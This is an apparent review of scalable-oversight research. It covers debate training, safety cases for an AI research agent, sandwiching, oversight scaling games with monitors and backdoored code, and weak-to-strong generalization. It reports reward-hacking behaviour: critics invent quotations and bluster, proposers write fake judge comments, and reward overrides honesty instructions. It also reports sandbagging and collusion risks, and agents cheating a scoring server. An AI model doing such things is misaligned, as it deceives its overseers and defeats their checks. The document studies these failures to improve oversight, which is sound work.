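Most experiments on debate use models that have never been rewarded for winning debates. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, because a system's incentives are hard to fix afterwards. They hoped that self-play would push a policy towards honest answers and keep it there. A judge's accuracy with untrained debaters is only a baseline, because training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether that is a correct answer or a trick.

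Researchers therefore have to track the accuracy of both the policy's answers and the judge's verdicts during training. The answers matter more, since the trained model answers users without a debate.

### Debaters trained on reading questions

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt with Claude 2. Two copies of the model argued for different answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other. An argument earned a higher reward the more strongly the judge preferred the answer it defended. The researchers trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These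 figures average over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge, which requires knowing the correct answers. The judge did not become noticeably more accurate as the debaters became more skilled.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first clear gain from training the debaters. They were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. The debater wrote two versions of each speech, and training made it favour the version that left the judge more confident in its side. By the end, it won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent. After this training, the judge sided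 with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Having an opponent apparently made looking for evidence more worthwhile.

The debaters' rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, though. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a single consultant, 75% after reading a consultant's case for each answer side by side, and 77% after a debate. The judge did just as well when the debaters spoke only once and could not reply to each other.

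Both experiments assigned answers to the debaters, who therefore spent half of their training defending wrong ones. The experiments could show whether a judge learns more from trained debaters, but not whether a model learns to answer correctly.

### A critic that attacked every solution

Two studies from 2026 came closer to the 2018 proposal by letting the proposer choose its own answer and hiding nothing from the judge. Both used mathematics problems, so the researchers could check the answers without using them in training. In the smaller study, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition problems. One copy proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether the solution was correct.

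The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose, ending higher than without a critic but lower than when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. In longer debates, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then argue against it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A judge as strong as the debaters did the same, but the change was slower and smaller.

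Some made-up numbers show how the proposer could improve while the judge got worse. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Once the critic has learned to bluster, the judge approves only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 84% to 43%. But a right solution is still six times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so the proposer still does better by being right. That incentive would disappear if the critic got the judge to reject everything.

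Each condition had only one run, so the ranking could change with more.

### DeepMind's runs on harder problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, used a stronger model and harder problems. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze, so it could not improve during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

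Each round of training worked as follows.

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same network as the proposer, with different instructions.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

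If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1 before penalties for bad formatting and excess length.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the same model. The baseline had no critic, so the judge graded solutions on its own, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The other replaced the judge with the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

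| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy that the baseline lost by relying on a judge. That percentage is very uncertain because it comes from four runs with a critic, three without one and one on the true answers. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share would be only 23%. The interval is also too narrow, since the team treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

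Accuracy after the peak matters more, because on tasks with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, while without one it fell even as the reward kept rising, much as Gao and colleagues had seen with learned reward models.

The team tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

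The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. It did this about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% point. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

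Tricks that fool the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from an AI judge than when they were based on the true answers. The team suspects that the same tricks fool a judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, the policy could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

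### Does it have to be debate?

Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, much as people do in preference learning, the policy hacked the reward faster than in the baseline. When the proposer had to present its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

In preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, however, had suggested that optimizing the critic adds little. The results may differ because the proposer keeps changing over a long training run, so the critic has to keep learning, while best-of-N involves only a single round of selection. The DeepMind team did not test this explanation.

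The runs ease one worry from 2018, that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. The team matched proposers from different stages of training against earlier and later critics. Both sides improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

Debate still performed worse than training on the true answers, possibly because the judge is hard to convince. In a side experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

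The task also made debate harder. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Finding a flaw therefore did not settle the question, and the judge might still have to work out the answer alone. Irving and colleagues had imagined debates in which refuting one point was enough to win.

### A weaker judge, and models told to cheat

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve problems itself. Without a critic, the policy fooled this judge even sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more, making the policy nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates before the standard judge.

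The debates themselves were less encouraging. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. The extra round nevertheless led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics.

In other runs, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in one solution. The reward gradually overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the normal runs. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the critic was instructed to mislead, although the judge's verdicts were less accurate.

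The team calls this a relatively mild test. The policy could get more reward just by ignoring a sentence in its instructions, whereas a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training might be harder to remove.

The reward also overrode instructions to be honest. By default, the critic was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any correct solution. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A second version of the instructions, which asked only for the strongest case against the solution, produced the same behaviour.

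### Keeping the critic short

The researchers limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words by reducing the reward for longer ones, and the main results depend on this limit. In preliminary runs without it, the critiques grew long, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers now think that a debater will learn to hack the judge by default unless the rules prevent it.

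A word limit is a crude fix, because 150 words may be enough to explain an error in a contest problem but not a hidden assumption in a long research paper. Even with the limit, the critic's output contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw.

In a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team argues that this behaviour matters less than it seems to. The critic's only job is to test the proposer's first answer as hard as possible, so debate can work as intended even if the critic lies. This argument gives up part of the 2018 hope that both debaters would tell the truth. The proposer and the critic are also the same network, so a model that spends half its training learning to bluster might do so outside debates as well. The team has not yet studied how debate training affects deception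 or sycophancy more generally.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Wells and colleagues emphasized that the critic increasingly exploited the judge, while the DeepMind team emphasized that debate reduced reward hacking. The DeepMind team attributes this difference mainly to the problems each team used. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognize correct solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The critic then has few real errors to find, and bluster may be the easiest way to win. DeepMind's policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

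The word limit is probably just as important. DeepMind's critic also dominated the debate until the researchers restricted it, so the two studies had similar results with an unrestricted critic. Their results with weak judges were similar too, since DeepMind's critic began to make things up once the judge could barely reason. Giving the critic the last word can't explain the difference, because both studies did so in their main experiments.

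The two studies also looked at different errors. DeepMind mainly wanted to stop the proposer from getting incorrect solutions approved, and its baseline shows how serious that problem can be. In the other study, the critic caused the judge to reject correct solutions. This often harms the proposer less, as long as correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones. Nobody has changed the problems, the word limit and the judge one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

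### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and does what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

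Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained to check papers debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Repeating the debate helps against careless errors by the judge but not against systematic ones. Suppose a sabotaged paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.03%. If it passes because of a mistake the judge makes every time, the chance stays at 20%.

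The argument depends on several requirements, and the training runs support few of them.

| Requirement | Evidence from training runs |
|---|---|
| Both debaters play nearly as well as they could | Partial: their improvement levelled off in DeepMind's runs |
| Neither debater deliberately avoids strong moves | None, and small experiments suggest a problem |
| Arguments with flaws that nobody can find don't win | None |
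| The judge reliably rewards correct answers | Partial: one AI judge in mathematics, with short critiques |
| The model stays honest while in use | None |
| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | Depends on how the company uses the model |

Levelling off doesn't show that the debaters have found their best strategies, because training can also get stuck. Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back strong moves, could produce the same pattern. Buhl and colleagues consider this a major gap in their sketch. One check they suggest is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed, to see whether the critic had better attacks available. In experiments with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer. According to DeepMind's blog post, debate gives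 an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, so models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

None of the training runs on reading or mathematics included a check for obfuscated arguments, and training did not succeed in the small test of prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, in theory and under their conditions, that protocol would have a further advantage over ordinary debate, because a developer could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. In DeepMind's baseline, by contrast, the reward rose while accuracy fell.

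The judge is perhaps the weakest part of training by debate. Buhl and colleagues want the judge to be a model that simulates human judgment, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases would not. None of the training runs used people as judges, and only one, with GPT-4 Turbo, used a judge trained on human verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate affected people and AI models differently, so results with an AI judge may not carry over to people.

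The sketch counts a model as honest if its answers are correct, but even at its best, DeepMind's policy got about a quarter of new problems wrong. Much of this was probably due to a lack of ability, since even training on the true answers left 23% wrong. But a safety case needs an upper limit on the error rate, and the error rates in these runs are far too high to support a low limit.

Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates and retraining while a model is in use, but nobody has yet tried this. The DeepMind team tested its policy on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which gives little evidence of how the policy would behave as the questions changed.

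A low error rate is enough only if no small number of errors can do serious damage. For example, if sabotage takes ten bad actions and the agent averages one error per run, sabotage is very unlikely to happen by chance. But an agent could have the same average by behaving perfectly in 99 runs and making 100 errors in the next. The sketch tries to prevent this by resetting the data centre between runs, so that copies can't coordinate, and by retraining often. The sketch doesn't apply to settings where a single error could be catastrophic.

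*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases, including this one, have moved away from the engineering practice they borrow. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify an existing system. The criticism only partly fits this sketch, which specifies the training method and precautions in advance and includes continued checks on the model in use. But the sketch covers only one hazard in detail. Malicious code and the agent's escape would need similar arguments, which nobody has yet written out.

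DeepMind's results improve the overall argument slightly, by showing that a critic can keep a judge useful for longer during training.

### Use by the leading laboratories

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That would include debate and iterated amplification. The remark is brief, and the paper is about another subject. Companies also don't disclose everything about how they train their models, so one may be using debate without having said so.

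Companies' publications are consistent with the remark. DeepMind presents its debate runs as research and plans to extend them to tasks whose answers no program can check. Deep Cogito, a start-up, says it uses iterated distillation and amplification, but does not mention human judgment in its published descriptions.

Companies also have little reason to adopt debate yet. When an answer key exists, training on the true answers is simpler and worked better in DeepMind's experiment. Debate might be more useful without an answer key, but nobody has measured its benefit there. DeepMind's debate runs also took longer to peak, partly because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two players stable and used half of each batch to train the critic. Using separate networks for the proposer and the critic would avoid interference between the two roles but double the memory required.

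## How supervision holds up as the gap in ability grows

Most oversight experiments test one judge against one stronger model. A method that works there may fail with the same judge and an even stronger model. A few researchers have therefore tried to measure how supervision changes as the gap in ability widens, or at least to design experiments that others can repeat as models improve.

### Sandwiching

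In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to write like a random internet user. People without medical training would try to get good advice out of it, and doctors would check the result. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

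The doctors cannot take part in the training. If they corrected even some of the answers, researchers would learn little from the experiment about supervising a system when no such expert exists.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. In one task, participants answered specialized exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the other, they answered questions about QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read a whole story.

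| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model had 52 billion parameters and is long obsolete, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. They did show that, just by chatting with an unreliable model, people could do better than either they or the model could alone. Participants asked about each answer option separately, restarting the chat in between, or asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

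Participants also trusted the results too much. When the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of reading questions. The conditions were favorable, since participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person, working alone, did better than the model. The experts who check the results must be better than the model, and as models improve, eventually no such experts will be left.

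Cotra thought a method that had worked in several fields, and for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. One reader of her post was more pessimistic and compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even though people have hired lawyers this way for centuries, an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract.

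### Oversight as a game with ratings

Sandwiching tests one gap at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure a whole range of gaps by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings give the overseer's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

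Here O is the overseer's rating and S is its opponent's. If O is 1,000 and S is 1,200, the overseer wins 1 / (1 + 3.16), or 24% of the time. If S is 1,400, the overseer wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected skill at the game to stay flat at low general ability, then rise, then level off. For example, a toddler who gets a little cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two players who have mastered noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

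They first checked this on a game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted curve.

Four other games stood in for real oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as general ability rose |
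|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Both sides improved, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | Judges improved, debaters' ratings stayed flat |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice sabotage in a program | Both sides improved, the saboteurs faster |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Monitors improved, the escaping AI's rating stayed mostly flat |

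The debate result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Two other sets gave a similar pattern, and on a fourth neither side's rating changed much. Each set contained only 20 questions. Engels and colleagues call the result promising because more persuasive debaters did not mislead judges more often. But it also means judges learned no more from strong debaters than from weak ones. The better judges may have known more of the answers beforehand, so their improvement doesn't show how much the debates helped.

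The saboteurs' improvement is less alarming than it looks because, although stronger models produced working backdoors more often, those backdoors were no harder to notice.

### A chain of overseers

If the gap in ability is too large for direct supervision, it might help to cross it in smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

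Suppose both sides of a game gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and they are evenly matched when their ability is equal. A single step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed 6% of the time, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success.

Now suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, and the gap in general ability is 800. One step again succeeds 9% of the time, but two steps succeed 25% of the time and four steps 33%. With eight steps, the rate falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. A chain therefore helps only in games that favour the overseer, and even then it can fail most of the time.

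Engels and colleagues estimated how often overseers would succeed in each of their games, using the best number of steps. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated rates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The rate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

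These figures are extrapolations from models with general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without levelling off, and that failures at different steps are independent. The study tested only single steps, never a chain. The models were also instructed to play the villain. A model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently, and two such debaters might cooperate against the judge.

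The least realistic assumption may be that when a supervisor wins a game against a stronger model, that model becomes fit to supervise the next one. A reviewer who catches a backdoor stops one piece of sabotage but doesn't make the model that wrote it more trustworthy.

If the same risk recurs, even a low failure rate adds up. Suppose each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control falls below one half after seven rounds.

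### Training directly on a weaker model's labels

Preference learning, amplification and debate all try to obtain good judgments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked how far a developer could get with poor ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers.

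They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on true labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels but would score 80% with true labels, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. A strong model that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. Debate recovered 45% of a similar gap in DeepMind's training runs, but the lower baseline there was a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts.

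The strong model can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from text. The labels may only need to show it which task to do. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answer, even when it disagreed with the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

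The results were much worse on the task that matters most for preference training, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. The strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on this task. When it was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary preference training will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

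On chess puzzles, training GPT-4 directly on a tiny model's labels worked badly, and the share of the performance gap recovered fell as the student got larger. It helped considerably to train two models of intermediate size in between, each on the previous model's labels. This method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

### Adding debate to the weak supervisor

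Better labels and better generalization from labels could work together. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for opposite answers over three turns. Four weak 7-billion-parameter models each learned the task from correct answers while reading different debates. The average of their predictions then served as labels for training the 14-billion-parameter model.

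| Task | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels made with debate | Strong model, true labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

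The shares look impressive because the gaps are small. On SciQ, debate raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, about a third of the 3.4-point gap. The last row is close to meaningless, because the questions had two equally common answers and even the model trained on true labels did about as well as a coin toss.

Much of the improvement also came from averaging over four sets of debates. With a single weak model that read one debate, the share on SciQ was 50%, only slightly above the 44% without debate. The experiment suggests that the two approaches are compatible, but models of 7 and 14 billion parameters are too close in ability to show whether debate helps when the gap is large.

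### AI agents as oversight researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four existing methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their methods to a server that returned the share recovered. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, at a total cost of about $18,000.

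That figure is for the chat task on which the agents had been improving their score. On new tasks, the same method recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's production training system. Anthropic thinks its simple scoring in that trial may partly explain the result, but also says that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

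Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to assess and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. "This kind" is an important qualification, because the server could score each idea only because it had the correct answers, which a supervisor lacks when a model is better than every expert. Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that checking results could replace finding ideas as the main bottleneck in safety research.

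In the later study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. Anthropic cautions that such benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

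### Extrapolating past the best experts

Every point on these trends comes from a task with known answers. Applying the trends to systems beyond all human experts means extending them past the point where anyone can check them. Cotra's argument makes this reasonable for a small step, from just below the best experts to just above them, but gives much less support for a large one.

A plateau just above the measured range would not show up in the 2025 data, but it could change the result substantially. In the evenly matched game, the straight line predicts that an overseer rated 1,600 will beat an opponent rated 1,800 in 24% of games. If the overseer's skill instead stops improving at a general rating of 1,400, slightly above the strongest model that Engels and colleagues tested, the same overseer plays like one rated 1,400 and wins 9%.

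Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general ability, may also become unreliable. They come from users who vote for the answer they prefer, and those votes will stop reflecting ability once users can't tell which answer is better.

These curves also leave out people, because all the overseers in the rated games were AI models. Stronger models made better overseers in most of the games, but human supervisors don't improve with each new generation of models. In a nested chain, people would supervise only the first model directly and would have to trust all the later models' reports.

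A strong model may learn human mistakes more easily than a weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But those students had no specific training in imitating small models before they were trained on the supervisor's labels, whereas future models will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and may predict human errors very well. They could then learn to give the answer a person would give, even when they could produce a better one. Today's models have also been trained on many human answers to the kinds of questions in these tests, which probably makes their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down.

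Bad trends in a method's performance are more informative than good ones. If a method already gets worse as the gap in ability between today's models widens, as direct training on weak labels did in chess, a developer has good reason not to rely on it for a larger gap. A good trend mainly supports a prediction about the next model, which developers can test when that model arrives, as long as they still have hard tasks with known answers. For debate, they would also have to check whether the judge can still follow the argument and whether the critic still judges solutions better than the judge does, which is the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed.
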